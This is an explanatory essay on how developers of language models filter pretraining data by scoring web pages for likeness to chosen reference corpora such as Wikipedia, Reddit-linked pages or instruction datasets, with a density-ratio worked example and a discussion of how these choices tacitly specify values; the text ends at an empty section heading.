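# Choosing a reference corpus: how example sets used to score AI training data specify values

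## The practice of scoring data by likeness to chosen examples

A developer training a language model may compare each page from a large web crawl with Wikipedia articles, score it for likeness, and discard the pages that score badly. A page of blog comments in a conversational style may be discarded because its wording is too unlike Wikipedia's.

Meta did something very close to this for LLaMA, a language model released in 2023, using a tool from an earlier project at the company. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained a small language model on Wikipedia and measured how well it predicted the words of other web pages, treating better-predicted pages as closer to Wikipedia. They noticed that some valid text, including blog comments and specialist forums, scored in the worst third because its vocabulary was so different, so they decided not to delete pages for scoring low.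 In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) used the tool to remove low-scoring pages. They then trained a second program to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites as a reference, and discarded any page it did not recognise. The remaining pages supplied 67 percent of LLaMA's training mixture.

Developers now commonly choose training data by gathering a modest number of examples of what they want and having a program score everything else on its likeness to them. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM (models from OpenAI, Meta and Google) among the systems whose makers filtered web text this way. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, describes such filtering as becoming standard. Wikipedia is the most familiar source of examples, but *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for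 Latvian* (2026) describes a filter that uses the Balanced Corpus of Modern Latvian instead. Developers also make similar comparisons later in training, when they decide which answers a model should give.

### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages, and companies seldom publish the details of all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account, because the Allen Institute for AI, which led the project, released the data and code for every stage.

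Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on a much smaller mixture that its makers had picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any passage but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

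Next, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. It still learns by predicting the next token, much as before, but the text now shows an assistant answering as the developers would like.

Developers then train the model on preferences and rewards. For training on preferences, they supply a preference dataset, in which each prompt comes with two answers, one marked "preferred" and the other "rejected". Training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For training on rewards, the model generates its own answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem, the scorer can just check the answer against the correct result. No such check exists for advice or an essay, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers.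 Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a source of answers to prompts.

The stages differ greatly in size. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of the 56 days that the larger Olmo 3 model needed, and everything afterwards took about nine. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that reused most of the later Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million demonstrations and then 150,000 pairs of answers. A determined team could read a fair sample of those, but nobody reads 5.5 trillion tokens. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) points out that this scale makes pretraining data to some degree unverifiable. A program therefore has to do most of the choosing, and people's judgement enters through the rules and examples they give it.

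### The parts of the practice

Whatever the stage, the practice has the same five parts.

1. The exemplar set is any collection of examples that someone has chosen to stand for what they want. When it consists of texts and serves to score documents for pretraining, it is a reference corpus.
2. The background set is the ordinary material with which a program contrasts the exemplars: random web pages, say, or a model's own answers.
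3. The features are the properties by which the program compares items. They may be counts of words and short phrases, or an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes to summarise a text.
4. The likeness score is a number for how much an item resembles the exemplar set, usually relative to the background set.
5. The cutoff is the rule that turns scores into decisions, such as keeping the top tenth.

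The filter that Nait Saada and colleagues built for their experiments shows the parts at work. They took equal numbers of documents from an exemplar set and from an ordinary web crawl, and turned each document into an embedding of 384 numbers. To these they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that weights the numbers and returns a value s(x) between 0 and 1 for a document x: roughly, how likely x is to be one of the exemplars rather than ordinary web text. (The ranking follows a density ratio, which is how probable a document is under the exemplar set divided by how probable it is under the background set.)

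The developer then sets a cutoff. To keep a fraction k of the crawl's documents, the developer keeps each document x for which C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k, where s(x) is the document's score and C(s(x)) is the share of the crawl with that score or lower. If k is 0.1, a document has to score in the top tenth of the crawl. The exemplar set can be much smaller than the crawl it is used to filter. In one case, the set held about 2,250 school science questions and the crawl held 32 trillion tokens.

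Developers usually call the score "quality", so they call such a program a quality filter. Some filters depart from this pattern. The CCNet score uses only a model of Wikipedia, with no background set. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 let some low-scoring documents through at random, and the Olmo 3 team repeated higher-quality documents in the training mixture.

In a pretraining filter, the exemplar set is a reference corpus, the background set is unfiltered web text, and the features are words or embeddings. The score and cutoff determine which documents the model is trained on. In a reward model that learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers, the demonstrations are the exemplars, the policy's answers are the background set, and the features are whatever the reward model has learned to detect. Training then pushes the policy towards higher scores instead of applying a cutoff.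 In a preference dataset, the preferred answers act as exemplars and the rejected ones as background. The model being trained learns its own features, and the preferred or rejected label on each answer serves as both score and cutoff.

The fit is loosest in the last case. When people compare two answers from the same model and mark the better one, nobody has picked the examples beforehand. The fit is much closer when the two answers come from different sources. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes developers who prompt a model with a set of stated objectives, collect the resulting curated answers, and train on the contrast between those and unfiltered answers.

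### Open and tacit value specification

Value specification means setting, openly or not, what an AI system should treat as good or better. Chalkidis divides it into questions about which objectives developers select, who defines them and through what process, how they are turned into something a model can learn, and which takes priority when two conflict. He argues that these choices, together with the choice of data, affect what a model ends up aligned with far more than the details of the training algorithm do.

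The open way to specify values is to write a list of principles. A developer states that the model should be helpful, should refuse illegal requests and should not spread misinformation, and anyone can read the list and object to an item. Some lists are more open than others, though. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents of six model families from five companies. All of them pursued some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but it was often unclear who had chosen these principles, and the developers rarely specified which should take priority when they conflict.

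A developer can express a preference tacitly by labeling a set of examples "high quality" without stating what makes them so. A critic then has to work out what the texts have in common, guess which shared traits the developer cared about, and find out which ones the program picked up. Encyclopedia articles, for example, share a formal tone, third-person narration, certain subjects and a degree of accuracy, and a score alone doesn't show which of these traits produced it.

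Some filters mix the two forms. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web text, began with written criteria. A language model gave sample pages up to five points for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren, and a smaller program learned to reproduce the scores. Although Wikipedia was not the example set, pages scored higher on average after Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had another model rewrite them in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to keep all the facts and add none. Across 100,000 web pages, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. An enthusiastic review of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, close to the usual cutoff of 3. They estimate that such rewriting would reverse the filter's decision on about 7 percent of pages.

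The researchers concede that automatic rewriting is imprecise, so the figures are approximate. The written criteria mention clear and coherent prose, but a schoolchild learns no more from a tea review in the third person than from one in the first, and nobody could have learned from the criteria alone that style would affect the scores so much. The language model that awarded the points was part of the problem. On 100 pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a great deal, human raters using the same criteria gave 0.77 points less on average than the model did.

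### "Quality" without a definition

A specification can be tacit even when the developer names the examples. The choice of examples is unacknowledged if the developer gives no reason for it or presents it as technical. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) notes that the GPT-3 and CCNet papers both cite Wikipedia as an example of high quality without explaining what "high quality" means.

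The two papers defend their filters by their results. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that filtering improved the prediction of other samples of text. Wenzek and colleagues trained word representations on different parts of their crawl and tested them on analogies. In English, representations trained on the third of the crawl most like Wikipedia scored 77.9, and those trained on the third least like it scored 62.0. An engineer could fairly call these gains a reason to filter, but they are a weaker reason for the particular choice of examples, since neither comparison tests one set of examples against another.

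The LLaMA paper is even less explicit about its standard of quality. Touvron and colleagues write only that the CCNet tool "filters low quality content". A reader has to consult the CCNet paper, or a later summary in *Dolma* (2024), an account of another training corpus, to learn that the tool measured quality by similarity to Wikipedia. None of this amounts to concealment, and OpenAI even printed the formula for its cutoff.

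Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, because nobody can collect a random sample of everything ever written. They object that developers often treat filtering as neutral preparation when it "necessarily implies a value judgment". At a minimum, they ask developers to document their criteria and give their reasons for using a source, even if the reasons are only that the text was available or that it worked. Three years later, *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a project on cleaning web text, still repeated that no universal standard for high-quality data exists. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, also hold that developers' values can enter through the definition of a quality filter, but they base this on Gururangan and colleagues' 2022 study and offer no new evidence.

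The complaint is that developers specify values when they choose an exemplar set, often without acknowledging it. This raises three questions.

The first question is who picks the examples. Data labelers are the visible candidates, but according to Ziems and colleagues, people with power over them, such as a project manager or a client, often decide which values take priority. The second is what values come in with the examples, which Gururangan and colleagues studied by running a copy of the GPT-3 filter on American high school newspapers. The third is how developers could make the choice open. They would have to state the choice and their reasons for it, and let affected people challenge it through a procedure that can change the result. OpenAI and Meta have started to do the first part by naming their reference texts, but this doesn't yet give anyone a way to challenge the choice.

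## How a likeness score ranks documents

A likeness score compares the exemplars with the background set, so a document's rank depends on both. A developer can therefore fill a reference corpus mostly with one kind of writing and still get a filter that discards that kind of writing. Anyone trying to infer a developer's values from a list of reference texts needs to know how the comparison works.

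### A classifier-based filter, step by step

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe a typical filter in unusual detail and test variants of it while holding the rest of training fixed. They drew a random background sample from web pages that simple rules had already cleared of spam and repeated text, then added an equal number of exemplars (instructions and questions with their answers), for about 400,000 documents in all.

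The next step turns each document into features. Li and colleagues used fastText, a small and very fast text-classification program, which worked from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) split the text "Alice is eating" into three words and two pairs, "Alice is" and "is eating". Their program assigns each word and pair to one of 10,000 numbered bins and counts how many land in each. The counts hold a good deal of information about a document's vocabulary and phrasing, but none about whether its claims are true.

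The classifier then weights the features and scores every document in the pool, and the developer keeps the top fraction k. Li and colleagues set k at 10 percent.

The method is crude, but it works. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on differently filtered text, and averaged each model's scores over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on the rule-cleaned web text gave a score of 27.5 with no further filter and 30.2 with the fastText filter. Filtering with a classifier that used embeddings as its features gave 27.2, slightly worse than using no classifier.

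### Why the ranking follows a density ratio

Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of reference texts and web pages in one pile and draws a document x from it. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of x under the reference corpus, and p_web(x) its probability under the background set. Before anyone looks at the document, the chance that it came from the reference corpus is one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the chance after looking:

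s(x) = ½ p_ref(x) / (½ p_ref(x) + ½ p_web(x)) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

This is the score that an ideal classifier would give. Now write r(x) for the density ratio, p_ref(x) / p_web(x), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by p_web(x):

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

A document that is equally probable under both sets has a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.5. A ratio of 9 gives a score of 0.9. Since s always rises when r rises, ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by density ratio. Unequal numbers would change the scores but not the order: with m background documents for every exemplar, the ideal score is r / (r + m), which also rises with r. (Some reward models rest on the same formula, with demonstrations in place of reference texts.)

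A real classifier only approximates this ranking, because it relies on its features and a limited number of examples. Under the formula, a page can rank high because the exemplars include a lot of text like it or because the web includes very little.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical web of 1,000 pages, 50 are encyclopedic, 150 are news, 400 are personal advice and 400 are spam. One developer picks reference corpus A, which is mostly encyclopedic. Another wants a model good at talking people through their problems and picks reference corpus B, which is mostly advice. The classifier in this example can tell the four kinds of text apart but makes no finer distinctions.

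| Kind of text | Share of the web | Share of A | Ratio under A | Share of B | Ratio under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 5% | 60% | 12 | 10% | 2 |
| News | 15% | 30% | 2 | 30% | 2 |
| Personal advice | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Spam | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Both developers keep the top 20 percent, or 200 pages. Under A, encyclopedic text ranks first and news second, and together they make up exactly 200 pages. Under B, the two tie for first, so the second developer keeps the same 200 pages. Both training sets are therefore one quarter encyclopedic text and three quarters news, with no advice, even though advice made up 60 percent of the second developer's exemplars.

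Under B, advice scores lower than news because it is already common on the web. Advice makes up 60 percent of the exemplars and 40 percent of the background, a ratio of 1.5, while news makes up 30 percent and 15 percent, a ratio of 2. The ideal scores are close, at 0.60 for advice and 0.67 for news, but a cutoff between them excludes all advice. Real categories overlap and scores vary within each one, so a real filter would probably let some advice through, though it would still be biased against common kinds of text.

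### Perplexity and importance sampling

Two other methods use a reference corpus differently, and each would treat the advice pages differently.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The developer trains a model on the reference corpus alone, uses it to assign each token of a web page a probability given the tokens before it, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. The page's perplexity is the exponential of minus that average. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Wenzek and colleagues trained a separate model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages, using very simple models that predict each token from the four before it.

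This score depends on the reference corpus and not on the background set, so a page does not score lower for resembling many others on the web. Reference corpus B contains more advice than anything else, so a model trained on it would tend to rank advice first if the kinds of text were otherwise equally predictable. They seldom are, and perplexity also penalises unusual vocabulary, which is why blog comments did badly in CCNet. The choice of method alone can therefore change the ranking considerably. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of data filters, compared a perplexity filter with a linear classifier, both trained on Wikipedia, and found a correlation of only 0.38 between their rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

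Importance sampling is an attempt to reproduce the reference corpus in its own proportions. The version by Xie and colleagues has three steps:

1. Estimate how common each feature is in the reference corpus and in the raw web text.
2. Give each web document a weight equal to its density ratio, calculated from those features.
3. Draw documents at random, without repeats, with chances proportional to their weights.

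With reference corpus B, each encyclopedic or news page has a weight of 2, each advice page 1.5 and each spam page 0. Multiplying each weight by the number of pages of that type gives totals of 100, 300, 600 and 0, which are the proportions of B. A sample of 200 pages would hold about 20 encyclopedic pages, 60 news pages and 120 advice pages, so advice stays at about 60 percent. The classifier used the same ratios, but the result differs because the developer now draws pages at random, with odds set by the ratios, instead of taking the highest-ranked pages first.

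The random draw can't supply text that the web lacks, though. A sample of 200 pages with the same proportions as reference corpus A would need 120 encyclopedic pages, but there are only 50.

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 compromised between the two approaches by letting in some low-scoring documents at random. For each document, it drew a random number β, usually small but occasionally large, and kept the document if its score exceeded 1 − β. Xie and colleagues object that nobody knows how much randomness to add and that the method guarantees nothing about the resulting mixture.

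### What filtering does to the exemplars

Developers often describe a filter as a way to get more text like the exemplars. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this claim in a paper posted in October 2025 as *The Data-Quality Illusion* and retitled in June 2026. They trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered web text, varying the exemplar set and the fraction kept. Their exemplar sets included OpenOrca (AI-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy web text), a set of mathematical web pages, and ARC-Easy (the school science questions), which was also the main test.

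Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the science questions. With the mathematical pages, however, accuracy dropped at the strictest setting, probably because the selected text was too specialised. The researchers then measured each model's loss on the exemplars, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. If strict filtering brought the training text closer to the exemplars, the loss should have kept falling as less text was retained. It did for ARC-Easy, but for all the other sets it fell and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the exemplars worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

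The density ratio explains the U. Saada and colleagues scored the documents in KnowledgePile itself and divided them into tenths. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth, the exemplars least like ordinary web text, and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. In effect, the filter had filtered the exemplars too. If τ is the lowest ratio that passes the cutoff, the remaining text has a density proportional to p_ref(x) / r(x) where r(x) is at least τ, and zero elsewhere. The developer included the advice pages in reference corpus B, but their ratio falls below τ, so they have no influence on what the filter keeps.

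This hidden selection helped the models on tests. When OpenOrca was the exemplar set, models trained on text chosen by a form of importance sampling predicted the exemplars better than models trained on filtered text, but answered test questions worse. When the exemplars were the test questions themselves, the models trained on importance-sampled text answered better, because a developer then wants text that closely matches the exemplars.

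A further experiment tested whether a developer with unlimited exemplars should train on them directly. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the crawl, which gave them a new exemplar set large enough to train on. A model trained on this set reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They then used the same set as exemplars to filter the crawl again, and a model trained on the top 1 percent reached 53.8 percent.

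These models were small, and "better" means better at a few standard tests. No exemplar set scored highest on all of them. The result still matters for value specification because it means a published list of reference texts can mislead. A critic could read every exemplar and still not know which ones had shaped the training data, since that also depends on what the web contained.

### Do the filters only remove noise?

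A defender of quality filters could reply that little of this involves values. Web crawls are full of spam, broken sentences and navigation menus. If a filter mostly discards those, it shows that the developer prefers readable text, which hardly anyone would dispute. It then also matters little whether the examples came from an encyclopedia or an advice column.

Some evidence supports this reply. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of quality filtering is "removing bad data at scale". *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning web text, reports that its model-based filter rejected documents mainly for garbled, fragmented or very noisy text, not for factual errors or the quality of their opinions. In the worked example, if both developers keep the top 60 percent, both keep every page except the spam, and the difference between A and B disappears.

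But developers usually remove obvious junk before they apply a likeness score. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured the stages on a random sample of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers start from. Simple rules cut the sample to 13 percent of its tokens, and deduplication and a classifier like Li and colleagues' cut it to 2.1 percent. The rules removed more than noise, since the one that kept only English removed 72 percent of the sample when applied alone. A classifier that runs after such rules has much less spam left to find. If the developer with reference corpus A first deletes the 400 spam pages in the example and then keeps the top tenth of the remainder, the filter keeps 50 encyclopedic pages and 10 news pages, and discards 540 pages of genuine news or advice.

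Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, provide the best test of the objection because they worked with text that was already clean. They took 200 billion tokens of web text that had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated, and used a program to label each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. They then applied two filters, FineWeb-Edu's and Li and colleagues'. Both raised the shares of science, health, history and politics. FineWeb-Edu's changed the mix of topics more, while Li and colleagues' kept far more entertainment, games, comment sections and creative writing.

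To find out how much these shifts mattered, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. This recovered 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on tests, so most of the benefit came from the change in topics and formats, and very little can have come from removing noise. For Li and colleagues' filter, it recovered only 35 percent. The rest must come from choosing particular pages within a category. The filter may favor pages with fewer misspellings and factual errors, as Wettig and colleagues suggest, or pages in some style that their categories don't capture.

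*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that when a filter used the same exemplars as Li and colleagues', many pages that scored zero were well-formed and informative, and often resembled the background set. This gives some reason to suspect that style affects the scores. The exemplars were questions and answers, and the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. The paper inspected extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

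The objection therefore holds for a lenient filter on raw web text but not for a strict filter on clean text. *Dolma* goes further, drawing on Gururangan and colleagues' work to describe the criteria behind such filters as "inherently ideological". That seems too strong for a preference for tutorials over shop pages, but *Dolma* is right that "quality filter" is a poor name for a program that does both jobs.

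Removing noise may also become a weaker reason to filter. Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on a small sample of the crawl, about 670 million tokens, and on five filtered versions of it, making many passes over the text. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. The researchers also added pages with their words shuffled at random, and with enough training the 330-million-parameter model improved on most of these mixtures.

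They project that, for a full 240-trillion-token crawl, unfiltered text would start to outperform text selected by a standard rule-based filter at around 10^30 arithmetic operations of training, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Filtering still helps at present compute budgets, and training on falsehoods that look like good text could still do harm. But if large models need less protection from junk, a developer who keeps only a tiny share of the web will increasingly have to justify that choice by arguing that the model ought to learn from that kind of text.

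### The cutoff, the background set and the features

The cutoff determines how much the exemplars matter. In the worked example, keeping 600 pages removes only spam, and keeping 200 also removes all the advice. The two developers get different mixes only when they keep 100 pages. Developer A then keeps equal amounts of encyclopedic text and news, while developer B keeps one encyclopedic page for every three news pages.

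Developers normally set the cutoff by test results or by how much text they need. In Li and colleagues' tests with models of about 7 billion parameters, keeping the top 10 percent of documents gave an average test score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for 15 percent and 38.7 for 20 percent. Larger training runs seem to favour more lenient cutoffs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share to keep rose from 3 percent in small runs to 30 percent in large ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar shift, from the top three of twenty quality tiers to the top six. Nait Saada and colleagues, however, saw no clear trend in their experiments and suspect that the 2025 result depends on extrapolation.

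*The Pile* (2021), which describes an early open training corpus of the same name, lists settings of a GPT-3-style filter that would keep between 6 and 59 percent of the web text. The corpus's makers chose the setting that kept about 24 percent because it gave them the amount of text they needed. Whether a forum post was kept could therefore depend on a target for the dataset's size, which was set without any judgment about forum posts.

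Developers can limit this effect by applying the score within topics. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring 40 percent of documents in each topic and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. This prevents a topic from disappearing because its pages score badly as a group. Developers then decide separately how much of each topic to include, and they can state that decision, which others can dispute. Filtering by score can still remove styles within a topic.

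The background set matters as much as the exemplars, but developers discuss it less. Suppose the second developer in the worked example had kept the same exemplars but taken the background sample from a different crawl, with 25 percent advice and 55 percent spam. The ratio for advice under B would rise from 1.5 to 2.4, advice would rank first, and the top 20 percent of the original web would be all advice.

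Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the background set in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. They started with random web pages, which they assumed to be mainly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", an assumption that already puts casual writing in the same class as boilerplate. They then tried pages that an earlier classifier had scored somewhat above the middle, which they describe as fluent but of low utility. In French, average accuracy on tests rose from 40.9 to 41.7 percent. This gain is no larger than the differences they saw in French when they changed only the random sample used to train the classifier, so it is weak evidence that the new background works better. The new background more clearly changes what the classifier learns to reject. It now learns to mark down readable prose that somebody considers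 not very useful, and people will disagree about which prose that is.

A background set can also introduce unintended preferences. The answers in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifier had learned to score short documents higher. The bias remained when they changed the lengths of the exemplars and disappeared only when they chose shorter documents for the background set.

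Features limit which differences between texts can affect the score. Xie and colleagues write that the choice of features and of the method for estimating weights specifies "what aspects of the data we care about". Counts of words and word pairs can distinguish formal from chatty prose but not a true sentence from a false one that uses the same words. Embeddings carry more information, but they make it harder to tell what the classifier has used. Turki and colleagues trained one classifier only on Nordic languages and found that it ranked French pages much as a French classifier did. They could not determine whether it had learned something general about good writing or just the formatting that Wikipedia text and instruction datasets share in every language.

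## Who chose the reference texts for language-model training

Developers seldom write the example texts for a pretraining filter. They usually take a collection that other people made for another purpose, such as an encyclopedia or the best-rated answers on a forum, and measure the rest of the web against it. Those people therefore help decide what a model should learn from, generally without knowing it. For GPT-3 they were mostly Wikipedia editors, publishers and Reddit users. More recent filters rely on language models and test writers.

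### Wikipedia, books and Reddit links

*AboutMe* lists OpenAI's reference texts for GPT-3 as Wikipedia articles, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish these from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, and filtering cut the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

The reference texts reflect choices that people made for purposes other than training a language model. Wikipedia's editors decided which subjects deserve an article and how an article should sound. Reddit users decided, by posting and voting, which pages were worth visiting. Publishers presumably selected many of the books, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes the two book collections in GPT-3's training mix only as "internet-based", so an outsider can't tell whose taste they reflect.

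OpenAI also trained directly on much the same sources, and repeated most of them more often than the filtered crawl because it viewed them as higher quality. The Reddit-linked pages made up under 4 percent of the available tokens but 22 percent of the training mix.

Chance softened the standard a little, because OpenAI's filter let in some low-scoring pages at random. The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution, in which large values are rare, and a setting called α controlled how rare. The chance of keeping a page with score s works out as

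P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

*The Pile* copied this rule with α set to 3. A page that scored 0 had a 1 in 8 chance of being kept, and one that scored 0.9 had a 3 in 4 chance. With α at 9, the strictest setting the paper lists, the chance for a page that scored 0 falls to 1 in 512.

OpenAI had released neither its data nor its models, so anyone who wanted to reuse its filter had to find substitute exemplars. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) used OpenWebText2, an open collection of pages linked from Reddit, without an encyclopedia or books. After trying its whole corpus as exemplars and rejecting it for "low sensitivity", *The Pile* also used OpenWebText2, so Reddit users alone chose the exemplars for both filters.

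Google's filter for PaLM used exemplars like GPT-3's. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes a reconstruction of that filter. The original kind of book collection was no longer available, so the researchers sensibly substituted Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. As a result, the rebuilt filter compares web pages partly with prose from a century ago.

CCNet used only Wikipedia as its reference corpus, with a different edition for each language. The English edition has a large and active community of editors, but some others have hardly any. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates and text in the wrong script from the non-English editions. About 28 percent of the articles were near-copies of others, mostly in editions that bots had largely written. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 percent of its articles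 as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "reference". Yet the editions for 113 of the languages with the fewest resources were in the cleanest group, which the researchers attributed to dedicated moderators. The audit came five years after CCNet and did not directly assess CCNet's models, but it is good evidence that "like Wikipedia" means a very different standard from one language to the next.

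LLaMA's second filter used pages that Wikipedia cites as its exemplars, so Meta again relied on Wikipedia's editors, this time for their choice of sources. Editors cite a page because it supports a claim, even if it is dull, one-sided or badly written. A citation is arguably a better sign of reliability than a resemblance to encyclopedia prose, and the cited pages include newspapers, official reports and other kinds of writing. Meta published very little about how the filter worked, so *RedPajama* (2024), an open re-creation of LLaMA's training data, had to guess Meta's type of classifier and cutoff score. It trained a classifier on 300,000 samples and set the cutoff so that the amount of text kept matched Meta's figure.

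### The DataComp-LM comparison

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared alternative sets of exemplars, a test that neither OpenAI nor CCNet had reported for its own exemplars. They changed only the 200,000 exemplars and kept the background set, the classifier program, the cutoff and the training recipe fixed.

Three of Li and colleagues' sets were conventional: Wikipedia, OpenWebText2, and an approximation of GPT-3's mixture. The fourth was new. Half of it came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models. The other half came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations simple enough for a five-year-old. Li and colleagues paired each question with its highest-voted answer, choosing the longer one in a tie, and kept the pair if the answer scored at least 5 and the question had at least three comments.

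With each filter, they kept the top 10 percent of documents and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. CORE is the average over 22 tests, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The last column is the same kind of average over all 53 tests. The MMLU column gives plain accuracy on a widely used multiple-choice exam, where guessing scores 25 percent.

| Exemplars | Who had judged them good | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tests |
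|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | Language models, Reddit voters | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3 mixture | Wikipedia editors, publishers, Reddit voters | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia editors | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | Reddit voters | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

Changing only the exemplars moved the CORE score by more than six points. The MMLU scores are too close to guessing to mean much. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues report that a model trained with the same settings on text that no classifier had filtered scored 38.3 on CORE, higher than the models trained using any of the three conventional sets. On these tests, a developer who followed the GPT-3 tradition would have got a better result without the filter.

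This doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to filter in 2020, because Li and colleagues applied their classifiers to text that simple rules had already cleaned. They tried looser cutoffs only with the new exemplars, and Wikipedia might have done better with a cutoff of 20 or 30 percent. They admit they couldn't sufficiently explore variation between training runs.

A second team found much the same pattern, however. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected web text by its similarity to various collections and averaged plain accuracy over ten tests. The average was 56.0 with no selection. Selecting for similarity to Wikipedia gave 55.9, to GitHub (a site for sharing computer code) 52.3, and to OpenHermes and ELI5 60.2. A collection of mathematics exercises did slightly better, at 60.4.

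Mathematics exercises seem an unlikely model of good web writing. Perhaps they worked because they are questions followed by answers, like most tests. But StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, scored only 56.3, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

### Filters and human judgments of quality

People should agree with a filter that finds good documents. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training, with three people judging each document. A recipe for five-spice noodles counted as good, and a page of dial-in numbers for a church prayer line as bad.

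The researchers then measured how well various filters reproduced the majority's labels, expressed as the chance that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one. The best and worst of their fastText filters both scored about 73 percent, although models trained on their selections differed in test scores. The filter that agreed most with people, at about 82 percent, used a language model to judge whether each page was suitable for training. Models trained on its selection had a CORE score of about 28.5, compared with more than 31 for several of the fastText filters. On most individual tests, agreement with people had no visible relation to performance.

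Li and colleagues conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents, and suggest that human curators may choose too narrow a range of text. The experiment was small, and the labelers agreed only 71 percent of the time. In this line of work, "quality" had come to mean whatever raised a model's test scores. The labelers were asked to judge how useful a document would be for training, not whether it was well written in the ordinary sense, and their instructions linked to a list of the tests the models would face. Even with that hint, volunteers who knew the field could not predict which text would raise the scores.

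### Language models as graders

For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face relied on a language model's judgment instead of a finished collection. Meta's Llama 3 graded sample pages against Hugging Face's written criteria. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades, because running a large model on every page would have cost far too much.

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) reports 450,000 graded pages and a macro F1 score of 0.50 for the classifier. Macro F1 combines two kinds of error and averages the result over the grades, and a classifier that matched every grade would score 1. The small classifier therefore only roughly reproduces a model's reading of a company's instructions. Some of its errors are harmless because confusing a 0 with a 1 doesn't change whether a page passes a cutoff of 3.

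In this form, the exemplars are pages that the model graded highly, rather than pages drawn from a particular forum or encyclopedia. The criteria are at least written in plain language, so a critic can object to the emphasis on schoolteaching without having to infer it from thousands of pages. A developer who wants to train a model on something other than lessons can also rewrite the grading prompt in an afternoon.

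### Test questions as exemplars

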